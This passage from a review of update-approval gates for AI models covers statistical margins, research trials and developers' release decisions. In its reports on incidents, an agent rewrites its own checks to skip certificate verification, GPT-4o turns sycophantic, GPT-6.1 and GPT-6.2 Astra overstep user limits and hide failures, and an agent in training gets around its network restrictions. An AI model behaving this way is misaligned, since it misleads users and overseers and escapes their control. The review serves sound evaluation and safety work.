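Even this many items wouldn't be enough for a 2-point margin. The method subtracts both 2-point error radii, so a candidate with no observed change and no observed evaluator bias would have a lower bound of −4 points. Reducing each radius to 1 point would take four times as many items, or about 580,000 per test for the first candidate.

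Most of the difference from the earlier figure of 620 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for every answer changing. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they used a Hoeffding test on small networks that read handwritten digits. With 35 to 37 items per digit, the error radius was about 41 points and the margin was only 3, so the gate kept the existing model in all ten runs.

A developer could use fewer items without giving up the guarantee. Lonkar mentions bounds that account for how much the results vary. With one of these, the empirical Bernstein bound, a 2-point evaluation radius for the first candidate would take about 3,700 items instead of 29,000 if 4% of answers change. Calibration is unnecessary if the everyday evaluator is the reference procedure, as when a program checks every answer. Because a candidate has to pass every protected test, a rule with one target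 doesn't need to divide the budget among the tests just to limit harmful acceptances.

Lonkar tested the method by simulating ten candidates at a time, with 3,000 repetitions per setting. Good candidates truly improved the target by 25 points and harmful ones worsened it by 10. The required gain was 5 points. When the evaluator overstated every change by 25 points, a rule without calibration accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 repetitions, while the calibrated rule never accepted one. With 5,000 items in each sample, the calibrated rule accepted 53% to 76% of the good candidates, and with 20,000 it accepted all of them.

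Calibration failed in another simulation, where its sample was unrepresentative. The evaluator overstated the audit results by 25 points but the calibration results by only 5, and the rule accepted at least one harmful candidate in every repetition.

These simulations support the correction for evaluator bias, but they used very large effects and never changed the protected capability. They therefore give no evidence about how well the rule catches forgetting. The proposal is a theory by one independent researcher, Lonkar, who has not tried it on a real agent.

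### Fixed and moving reference versions

Small losses can add up when a rule always compares the candidate with the model it would replace. If the rule allows a 2-point drop each time, ten accepted updates could lower a score by 20 points.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this problem in software that classifies patients as having a condition or not. Drug researchers call it "bio-creep", where each new drug in a series can be slightly worse than the last and still pass a non-inferiority trial. Feng and colleagues counted an update as acceptable if it was non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. They simulated a developer whose updates alternately favoured two measures, the share of sick patients the software detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. Each update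 raised one measure by 1.25 points and lowered the other by 2.5, which was within the non-inferiority margin of 5 points. Every update was acceptable compared with the one before it, but both measures fell by 1.25 points every two updates.

Both measures declined substantially when the approval rule compared each candidate with the latest approved version. Rules that required each candidate to be acceptable compared with all previously approved versions limited the decline.

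A fixed reference limits the total loss directly. If every candidate must stay within 2 points of the original version, even the hundredth accepted version can't be more than 2 points worse. But developers may eventually have to replace the reference, for instance because it depends on a tool that no longer exists. Lonkar gives this replacement its own non-inferiority test and its own share of the error budget.

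Let $R_0$ be the original reference and $R_1,\dots,R_K$ its replacements. Suppose that on a protected capability, each replacement $R_{i+1}$ is at most $\rho_i$ worse than $R_i$, and the current version $V$ is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than $R_K$. The total change can be written as

$$Q(V)-Q(R_0)=\big[Q(V)-Q(R_K)\big]+\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\big[Q(R_{i+1})-Q(R_i)\big]$$

because all the scores between $Q(V)$ and $Q(R_0)$ cancel. The first bracket is at least $-\varepsilon$, and each term of the sum is at least $-\rho_i$. Therefore

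$$Q(V)-Q(R_0)\ge-\Big(\varepsilon+\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\rho_i\Big)$$

With ten changes of reference at 1 point each and a current margin of 2, the rule permits a loss of 12 points.

| Reference for protected capabilities | Loss permitted after ten accepted updates |
|---|---|
| Latest accepted version, 2-point margin | 20 points |
| Replaced ten times at 1 point each, current margin of 2 | 12 points |
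| Original version, 2-point margin | 2 points |

These are the largest losses the rules permit, and actual losses may be much smaller. The bound is guaranteed only if every test gave a correct lower bound, which Lonkar's method makes at least 95% likely with a budget of 0.05. The measure and the mix of questions must also stay the same throughout. If users start asking different questions, a developer can't simply add old losses to new ones. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out a similar limit on earlier methods for controlling errors across many approvals, which assume the data keep coming from the same distribution.

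A rule that compares updates only with the original model has a drawback too, because it doesn't protect later gains. If a system's Hindi score rises from 70% to 85%, the rule would let it fall back to 68%. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds, then alternately declined and improved for ten rounds at a time. Comparing them only with the first model did about as badly as approving every update.

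A developer can protect later gains by requiring each candidate to stay within the margin of every previously accepted version. In the Hindi example, the score could then fall no lower than 83%. For a single candidate, the extra comparisons don't require stricter tests, because the candidate must pass all of them. But the developer has to keep the old versions working so it can run them on fresh items. Doing so is usually easy for a skill document, but may be impossible if the system relies on a model that another company has withdrawn.

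### Choosing the margins

The acceptable amount of loss depends on how often people use a capability and how much each failure harms them, and no statistical method can determine it. If an assistant answers a million questions in Hindi each month, a 2-point margin permits up to 20,000 more wrong answers a month. The developer can ask whether users would accept those extra errors in return for the update's intended gain.

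When the success rate for a capability such as refusals is already close to 100%, it is clearer to set the margin as a limit on failures, because a small drop in percentage points can greatly increase the number of failures.

Some systems base the margin on the noise in their tests. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes an agent for analysing sports data that periodically simplifies its own components. By default, it accepts a simplified version if the score falls by no more than its threshold for evaluation noise, which avoids rejecting a simplification because of a random fluctuation. But a noisier test would then permit a larger loss, and a developer could widen the margin just by using fewer questions. The system also compares only the observed scores, so a version whose true loss equals the margin would pass about half the time. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing margins by what a loss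 would mean in use, regardless of the uncertainty about the candidate.

Narrower margins require more test items. In the earlier example, halving the margin from 2 points to 1 raises the requirement from 620 items to about 2,500. If a developer can't run enough items for the margin users need, the test is inconclusive. Lonkar recommends recording inconclusive results separately from rejections, although the incumbent stays in both cases. A rejection suggests that the candidate needs more work, while an inconclusive result may only mean that the test was too small.

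The choice of the required gain $\delta$ matters because every update carries some risk to capabilities outside the tests, and a tiny improvement may not justify that risk even if it is real. Schmidhuber suggested a minimum gain in efficiency to prevent long series of trivial changes. Feng and colleagues mention a commercial reason for a minimum gain, since manufacturers have sometimes changed products mainly to extend patents or make comparison harder for competitors.

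A margin on average accuracy does not limit negative flips. If users depend on particular results staying correct, the developer can set a separate limit on flips, for example 3% of items.

### Rare and severe failures

An ordinary margin gives almost no protection against rare disasters. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records by mistake in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. A 2-percentage-point margin would let an update raise that rate to about 201 in 10,000. Lonkar notes that average scores can obscure such events and recommends separate hard limits or measures of the event rate.

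Testing can establish an upper limit on the failure rate, but it takes many trials. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-q)^n$, which falls below 5% when $n$ exceeds about $3/q$. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks therefore needs about 30,000 representative trials with no failures. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would fail that test about 95% of the time, and the incumbent might fail it too.

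It is usually better to make the failure impossible, or at least much harder. The developer can remove the agent's permission to delete records, or require a person to approve each deletion. Other mandatory checks can limit which tools the agent may call, which addresses it may contact and how much money it may spend. Lonkar recommends enforcing such requirements with fixed rules where possible, and advises against relying only on a trained classifier when a violation would be unacceptable.

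These checks have to stay outside the agent's control. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent could rewrite its instructions for coding tasks and its own procedure for improving them. Some of the tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, so the agent added a lasting instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on clean tasks. A mandatory check for disabled certificate verification could have blocked the first harmful update, however well the update scored, as long as the agent couldn't edit the check.

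Limiting a model's permissions cannot prevent some severe failures, such as giving dangerous instructions in a conversation. For these, a developer can keep a set of known serious cases and require the candidate model to pass all of them. This catches the return of an old fault with far fewer tests than estimating the overall failure rate would require. Passing the set does not show that new faults are rare, and the result is even less informative if developers train candidates on the same cases.

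## How well do acceptance rules work when they are tried?

Researchers have tried several acceptance rules, and when they compared strict rules with looser ones, systems usually ended with higher scores under the strict rules. Most of the trials changed skill documents while keeping the model fixed, so they are only indirect evidence about weight updates. The statistics of acceptance are the same in both cases, but the size and pattern of capability losses may differ.

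The rules in these trials are also simpler than the general rule described above. Most pool all the test items and limit the total loss, instead of setting a separate margin for each protected capability.

### Counting wins and losses separately

Agents that edit their own skill documents often keep any edit that raises the average score on a validation set, a fixed collection of tasks for comparing versions. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a stricter rule. SAGE runs the incumbent and candidate documents on the same items. It counts the wins $w$, which only the candidate solves, and the losses $\ell$, which only the incumbent solves. It accepts the candidate if

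$$w-\lambda\ell>0,\qquad p<\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\ell}{n}\le\tau$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of a loss relative to a win and is at least 1, $n$ is the number of items the incumbent solves, and $\tau$ is the largest share of those items that an edit may break. $p$ comes from an exact test of whether the wins could be due to chance, and $\alpha$ is the significance level.

The test starts from a candidate that only breaks even, so that wins are exactly $\lambda$ times as common as losses. Each changed result is then a win with probability $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, and $p$ is the chance of at least $w$ wins among the $w+\ell$ changed results:

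$$p=\Pr\left[\text{Bin}\left(w+\ell,\ \tfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)\ge w\right]$$

The paper's formula uses a strict inequality, but the paper also gives $p=1$ when no results change, which is true only if the formula uses "at least" instead.

With equal weights ($\lambda=1$), a candidate with 8 wins and no losses has $p=(1/2)^8\approx0.004$ and passes at the 5% level. A candidate with 5 wins and 3 losses would also raise the average, but it fails with $p\approx0.36$. If a loss counts double, the candidate with 8 wins and no losses barely passes, with $p\approx0.039$. The candidate with 5 wins and 3 losses then also fails the first condition, because $5-2\times3$ is negative.

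Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with the average-score rule on five benchmarks, using four open models. An existing system, SkillOpt, proposed the same number of edits for each rule, with the same token budget. The regression rate is the share of items solved by the current document that fail after an accepted edit. The table averages the results over the four models.

| Benchmark | Regression rate, average-score rule (%) | Regression rate, SAGE (%) | Gain in final score with SAGE (points) |
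|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro (questions about office documents) | 41.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| LiveMath (advanced mathematics) | 34.8 | 0.0 | 15.4 |
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 17.4 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with search results) | 4.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, regression rates ranged from 2.4% to 45.6% under the average-score rule and from 0% to 5.1% under SAGE. SAGE had the higher final score in every combination, by 8.73 points on average. The item-by-item comparison alone accounted for 6.20 of those points, and the exact test added the other 2.53.

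Some of these results are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't report how often they repeated each run, the values of $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\tau$, or which items they used to measure regressions. If they used the same items that the gate had checked, the cap partly explains the low rates. A rate of exactly zero on three benchmarks would be surprising if the items were new, since even an unchanged model often fails some tasks it passed before.

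Preventing regressions also can't explain the whole gain. With the model GLM-5.2 on SearchQA, both rules had a regression rate of 2.4%, yet the final score was 8.4 points higher with SAGE. Rejecting lucky edits may have helped, or the two runs may have differed by chance.

### A limit on regressions

*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the gate itself matters, because the researchers removed parts of their method one at a time. Their agents work with electronic health records. In the main benchmark, MedAgentBench, an agent has to look up patient data and enter medication orders in the format a hospital server requires.

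GRASP starts with an empty library of skills and considers an update after every 48 training tasks. A model groups the failures by cause, such as a forgotten date filter, and writes up to four candidate edits, each of which adds, changes or removes a skill. The gate then tests the current library and every candidate on 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had failed and half passed.

Write $F_I$ and $F_C$ for the number of previously failed tasks that the incumbent and the candidate now pass, and $R_I$ and $R_C$ for the number of previously passed tasks that they now fail. GRASP accepts the best candidate that satisfies both

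$$(F_C-F_I)-(R_C-R_I)>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_C\le R_I$$

The first condition requires a net improvement. Under the second, a candidate can't make up for extra regressions by fixing more failures. However, the second condition compares totals, so a candidate could repair two of the incumbent's regressions, break two other tasks, and still meet it.

The test is also small. Suppose the incumbent still passes all 18 tasks it passed before, while a candidate breaks 5% of such tasks in general. The chance that the candidate passes all 18 and the test misses the damage is $0.95^{18}$, or about 40%.

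Even so, GRASP raised the score of the open model gpt-oss-120b on new MedAgentBench tasks from 40.6% without skills to 88.8%. The best of five other self-improvement methods reached 67.8%. GRASP also raised the scores of four other models by 17.2 to 40.3 points. The next table shows how gpt-oss-120b did when Moll and colleagues changed the gate.

| Version | MedAgentBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full GRASP | 88.8 |
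| No separate limit on regressions | 81.8 |
| Candidates tested only on previously failed tasks | 80.2 |
| Same tests run, but the edit chosen at random | 67.2 |
| Every edit accepted, four candidates per batch | 63.5 |
| Every edit accepted, one candidate per batch | 40.1 |
| No skills | 40.6 |

Without a gate, an agent that made one edit per batch did no better than an agent with no skills. Choosing at random after running all the tests was also much worse than using the results, so extra computation doesn't explain GRASP's advantage. The evidence for the separate limit on regressions is weaker. The limit added 7 points, but scores with the full method had a standard deviation of 5.8 points between runs, and the altered versions had only three runs each.

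A gate also works better on some kinds of stored advice than on others. Moll and colleagues added the same gate to the five rival methods, some of which only accumulate notes. With one candidate at a time, the rivals' scores rose by 1.6 to 15.0 points on familiar kinds of task but didn't improve on unfamiliar kinds. GRASP keeps at most ten skills and can rewrite or delete them, which probably helps it replace narrow advice with more general instructions.

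Most of GRASP's model calls go to testing. Each batch took 534 calls, 411 of them for the gate, compared with 145 for a method that adds a note after each failure. However, the finished agent has less text to process with GRASP, whose library averaged 5,600 tokens, while the notes grew to about 34,500.

### A gate for weight updates

Direct evidence from weight updates is much scarcer. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) added a gate to SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data. In each of 12 runs, Qwen2.5-7B learned from eight passages in turn, with a new low-rank adapter for each. From the second passage on, the gate measured how much each update harmed the model's performance on questions about earlier passages. If the harm exceeded a budget, the gate shrank the update by multiplying the adapter's weights by a factor between 0.1 and 1. If no factor in that range brought the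 harm within the budget, the gate rejected the update.

A developer can set the budget in one of three ways. The simplest is to limit the fall in accuracy. The second is to limit the loss of confidence, measured as the extra bits per token the model needs to encode its own answers. The number of bits rises as the model gives its chosen words lower probabilities. The third is to limit the KL divergence between the models before and after the update. Hoy and Celik tried two thresholds for each. The table shows the average change in accuracy over all eight passages, from the original model to the final one.

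| Budget | Threshold | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 7% | +5.0 |
| | 10% | +4.1 |
| Extra bits per token | 0.08 | +2.7 |
| | 0.06 | +1.8 |
| KL divergence, bits per token | 0.7 | +1.9 |
| | 0.5 | −2.5 |

The best result was an average gain of 5 points per passage. The paper describes it as a 40% improvement, but that figure is the sum of the gains on eight passages (+0.397). The average accuracy on each passage had a standard error of about 5 to 10 points, so the ranking of the three budgets is uncertain. The trial had no run without a gate, so it can't show how much forgetting the gate prevented.

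A limit on each update can permit a larger total change. With a KL budget of 0.7 per update, the final model was 1.56 bits per token away from the original, more than twice the limit. Part of this distance may come from the first update, which had no gate because there were no earlier passages to protect.

With the 7% accuracy budget, a gate that could shrink updates accepted 43 of 84 unchanged, shrank the other 41 and rejected none. A shrunken update keeps only some of the new learning, so a developer should check that the target gain is still large enough.

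### Simulations and logical checks

A developer can also try to repair a candidate that damages an earlier capability. Liu, Chen and Wang tested this for skill documents in *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026). Their method shows a model what a proposed edit improved and what it broke, then asks for a rewrite that keeps the improvement without the damage. The gate accepts the rewrite only if it improves results on the current kind of task and causes no net loss on the earlier kinds that the gate checks.

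They first studied the idea in 11,300 simulated worlds, without running a language model. Each simulated agent was a list of capability scores between 0 and 1. An update always raised the capability it targeted and could raise or lower the others.

| Rule | Average forgetting | Final average score | Updates that harmed an earlier capability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 0.387 | 0.462 | 51.4 |
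| Test only the current capability | 0.386 | 0.464 | 51.1 |
| Semantic projection, checking up to two earlier capabilities | 0.171 | 0.681 | 24.8 |
| Check and repair all earlier capabilities | 0.000 | 0.889 | 0.0 |

The simulation illustrates why a gate that checks only the target capability gives little protection. It doesn't show that a model can repair real instructions, because Liu and colleagues set the chance of a successful repair at 70% or 90%. Semantic projection also slowed learning. In simulated worlds where updates interfered with one another, it made the immediate gain on the current capability 0.029 lower than with no gate. They had decided in advance that a loss of up to 0.02 would be acceptable.

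They then ran a small trial with GPT-5.4 on spreadsheets, search questions, software functions and scanned documents. The final document scored 77.5% on new tasks, compared with 72.5% for the starting document and 73.1% for a method that tested only the current kind of task. Two further runs allowed more repair attempts but accepted none of the extra repairs, and their final documents scored 73.1% and 70.3%. The differences among these three runs are therefore probably mostly due to chance, and they are as large as the method's apparent advantage.

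Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, checked something different, namely whether a gate's program follows its own rules. The gate has five of them:

- It adopts a change only after a verified gain and a test against attacks.
- The system proposing the change can't edit the gate.
- A developer can reverse any adoption in one step.
- At least some of the tests must be fresh.
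- The gain must be in correctness as an outside check measures it, whatever confidence the model reports.

Soni's program checked all 72 possible input combinations for a simplified model of the gate and found no rule violations. It also flagged five deliberately faulty versions, one for each rule, which is good evidence that the check can detect such errors.

This kind of proof covers the gate's logic but not its measurements. If a faulty benchmark shows a gain that doesn't exist, the gate will accept the update even if its logic is correct. Soni also reports one run in which a small model's accuracy rose from 20% to 70% while the gate rejected a candidate that only sounded more confident. He acknowledges that all these results come from his own test suite.

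### The Two-Gate rule and its ceiling

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical answer to how large a gain must be to outweigh the losses a gate permits. The answer applies to changes to an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a fixed model.

Let $J(V)$ be the average score of version $V$ over all user tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $Z$ be the share of attempts on which the incumbent $I$ fails. The other attempts are the successes the developer wants to retain. If an agent fails a certain task 30% of the time, 30% of that task's weight goes to the failed group and 70% to the retained group. The overall change with candidate $C$ is then

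$$J(C)-J(I)=L+(1-Z)\,\bar c$$

where $L$ is the contribution from failed tasks to the overall score and $\bar c$ is the average change on retained tasks. Suppose the size of the change on retained tasks, up or down, averages at most $\delta$. In the worst case every one of these changes is a loss, so $\bar c\ge-\delta$ and

$$J(C)-J(I)\ge L-(1-Z)\,\delta$$

An overall gain is therefore certain if $L>(1-Z)\delta$. With a 20% failure rate and an allowed change of 0.05, the gains on failed tasks must add more than $0.8\times0.05=0.04$, or 4 points, to the overall score. Failed tasks are a fifth of the total, so their average score must rise by more than 20 points.

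The Two-Gate rule applies this result to test data. The first gate requires a large enough estimate of $L$, and the second requires the estimated change on retained tasks to be at most $\delta$. The rule also accepts a candidate only if the guaranteed gain is still positive after subtracting a margin for measurement error. If the limits on measurement error hold throughout, the guaranteed gains of successive updates add up.

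The same calculation puts a ceiling on progress. The contribution from failed tasks can't exceed the distance to a perfect score, so $L\le 1-J(I)$. A candidate can meet the condition only if $(1-Z)\delta<1-J(I)$, which means

$$J(I)<1-(1-Z)\,\delta$$

If every attempt scores either 0 or 1, then $J(I)=1-Z$ and the condition becomes $Z>\delta/(1+\delta)$. For $\delta=0.05$, the failure rate $Z$ must be above 4.8%, so once the agent succeeds more than about 95.2% of the time, the rule can't approve any candidate, even a perfect one. A total allowance of 2 points for measurement error would lower this maximum success rate to about 93.3%.

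The ceiling comes partly from counting every change on retained tasks as a loss, when some may be improvements. Cai and colleagues propose a second rule that subtracts only the losses the tests find, plus an allowance for error. If retained tasks change by an average of 5 points but only 1 point of that is loss, the gain needed in the example above falls from 4 points to 0.8, before the error allowance.

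This rule can approve improvements beyond the first ceiling, but testing them requires more runs. Cai and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the expected number of test runs grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining distance from a perfect score, so halving that distance at least doubles this lower limit.

### Stalled progress

A strict acceptance rule can prevent harm but also block improvements. Cai and colleagues had agents propose 288 changes to a program for solving data science problems, and their validation rule approved only two. When they retested the candidates with three new runs per task, an estimated 26% to 38.5% met the target, depending on how the agent had written the changes. These estimates are very uncertain.

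The roughly one-third of changes that met the target weren't necessarily improvements. The target required failed tasks to add at least 5 points to the overall score, but allowed an average change of up to 50 points on retained tasks. By the formula above, meeting the target guarantees an overall gain only if the incumbent fails more than 90% of the time.

The evidence of a missed opportunity is much stronger for one rejected candidate. In the original 48-task test, the candidate's gains on failed tasks added an estimated 14.6 points to the overall score, but the lower confidence bound was 3.8, below the required 5. Further runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the retested tasks. More testing would probably have led the developer to accept the candidate.

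Small tests can also stall progress by rejecting harmless edits. In the trial by Liu and colleagues, the agent accepted four updates to its document in 20 opportunities. The gate checked each earlier capability with eight tasks and allowed no net loss. Suppose an edit harms nothing, but each task has a 5% chance of changing from right to wrong between runs and a 5% chance of changing from wrong to right. The edit would show a net loss on one eight-task test about 25% of the time.

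### Worn-out test sets

Reusing the same tests brings back the selection bias described earlier, because some accepted edits will just happen to suit the validation set's particular questions. SAGE's exact test limits this risk for a single comparison, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they reused the validation set throughout each run and didn't control the risk across the whole series of comparisons. The exact test can't do this alone because it assumes that the validation items played no part in shaping each candidate.

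Reusing test items doesn't always do serious damage. GRASP went through its training tasks five times and drew its gate tests from them, and gpt-oss-120b still scored 88.8% on separate tasks of the same kinds. But a developer who wants a guarantee needs new items for each candidate. At the earlier figure of 1,150 items for each of five protected capabilities, testing one candidate a week would use about 300,000 items a year.

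### Untested abilities

A gate can't detect a loss on tasks unlike the ones it tests. Moll and colleagues kept some kinds of task out of training and testing until the end. The next table shows the scores on these tasks without skills and with GRASP. MedAgentBench-v2 is a later version of the benchmark with more multi-step decisions.

| Model | MedAgentBench, unfamiliar tasks (%) | MedAgentBench-v2, unfamiliar tasks (%) |
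|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.7 → 56.3 | 75.2 → 86.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.1 → 52.3 | 83.6 → 67.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.1 → 41.7 | 76.3 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 → 27.2 | 84.9 → 82.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 → 80.6 | 82.7 → 80.0 |

The skills helped greatly where the models had started very weak. On MedAgentBench-v2, where they started strong, three of the five models got worse despite the gate. The largest decline, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, is uncertain because its five runs had a standard deviation of 22.5 points. Four of the five rival methods did even worse with that model, so the gate may have limited the decline.

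An accepted skill can also become harmful when the system around it changes. Skills from MedAgentBench lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on another health record benchmark from 51.5% to 47.2%, apparently because the two benchmarks require different formats for using tools. A developer who connects an agent to a new tool should therefore test the new connection and retest the agent's old skills.

The Two-Gate rule's guarantees cover only average scores, so an update can satisfy them and still remove a whole capability. If questions in Hindi make up 5% of the tasks an assistant now handles correctly, an update could make the assistant fail all of them without exceeding an allowed average change of 0.05. The SAGE, GRASP and STABLE trials didn't set separate margins for individual capabilities, and none of them tested whether the updated system still refused harmful requests.

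## How do developers and regulators decide on updates in practice?

Developers of the best-known AI models compare each new version with its predecessor, but they rarely say in advance how large a loss of capability would stop a release. They mostly decide by judgement. Medical device regulators have gone further, and in the United States a manufacturer can agree its acceptance criteria with the government before making an update.

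### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a weight update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had gone through a long review, described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

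Some of the expert testers who tried the model before release reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it hadn't asked these testers to look for it, and some of them were more worried about changes in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests of deception and false statements more to track progress than to block releases. With only a few testers' unease to weigh against good scores, OpenAI released the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

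The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on those same ratings. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a more sycophantic model could score higher in both training and the test.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the model's earlier weights, which took about 24 hours.

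OpenAI also changed its release rules so that problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if the evidence is indirect or comes only from testers' impressions. It promised to add tests of sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future, with their known limitations. These rules give testers' doubts more influence, but they set no limit on how much worse a behaviour may get.

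It is still unclear whether the sycophancy came from forgetting or from training that rewarded it. OpenAI's account suggests that training rewarded it. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer account, OpenAI added that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. However, OpenAI described this as an early assessment, and the public evidence doesn't include an experiment that would settle the question. OpenAI could repeat the training without the thumbs ratings and check whether the model still became sycophantic. If it did, forgetting or one of the other changes would be a more likely cause.

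### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI made the opposite decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its most capable public model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the candidate was less prone to "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. But it was worse at staying within the limits users had set. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable in describing what it had done.

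*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work. Jain also said safety and alignment involve a trade-off. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use, but one that never gives up may bypass obstacles that were put there on purpose.

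The decision came a few days after OpenAI paused work on its most capable models because an agent in training got around its network restrictions. OpenAI said the agent was a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

As with GPT-4o, nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-6.1 lost its restraint through forgetting or because training rewarded overstepping. Rewarding finished tasks could have taught it to overstep if some of the rewarded attempts had also broken the user's limits. Training on long tasks could instead have weakened its restraint as a side effect, through the safety-erosion mechanisms described earlier. Searching the rewarded attempts for broken limits would help separate these explanations. OpenAI said in September that it would investigate the cause, but I have found no published answer as of late November.

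On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) links the delay to OpenAI's wish for stronger safeguards. But both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, a weakness similar to one that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1.

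In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) relays a report that the new Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests. Owen warns that the headline gives neither a cause nor a clear basis for comparison. A doubling could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%, a difference that would matter to users. The press accounts of the September decision give no scores for GPT-6.1 either. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the two models differently, since GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Without the numbers and a margin set beforehand, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both.

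### Comparisons in system cards

Developers publish most of their comparisons in system cards, the reports on safety testing that accompany new models. OpenAI now publishes one even for some small updates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), issued for an update in October, has sections on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's rules), false statements, health, obeying restrictions and "blocker deception". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section on blocker deception. Repeating a test across updates makes a slow decline easier to notice.

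A comparison between two versions of a model is fair only if both are given the same test. In September 2026, OpenAI changed some of its alignment tests and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the revised tests to that model's card. It also corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had configured the earlier test incorrectly. Such an error can make a model appear to have regressed when it hasn't, or hide a real regression.

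In the best-known published regression with numbers, Google reported in spring 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Flash, then available as a preview, did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on two automated safety measures, by 4.1% for text prompts and 9.6% for prompts with images. Google attributed part of the decline to false alarms by the automated grader. It also acknowledged a tension between following instructions on sensitive topics and keeping to its safety policy, because a model that follows instructions more faithfully also follows more harmful ones. If Google's explanation is right, much of the real decline came from this tradeoff rather than from forgetting.

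In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour was about as low as its predecessor's, but that the model was more inclined to act without permission when operating a computer. Anthropic judged that none of the increases it found was large enough to affect its decision to release the model. That judgement may well have been correct, but readers can't compare the increase with a limit set before the test.

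Outside testers sometimes get less favourable results than the developer. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute instead tested whether a model working on a permitted task would attack targets outside that task. Mint reports that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the target relies on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

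The two results are compatible, because a model can refuse malicious users more often and still overstep on its own initiative. The institute had also switched off OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse, so the public product may behave better. The institute counted completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as willingness. If GPT-5.6 Sol tried just as often but failed more, Astra would be more dangerous without being any less restrained. OpenAI justified releasing such a capable model by citing the protections it had added, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes much stronger safeguards against harmful cyber actions.

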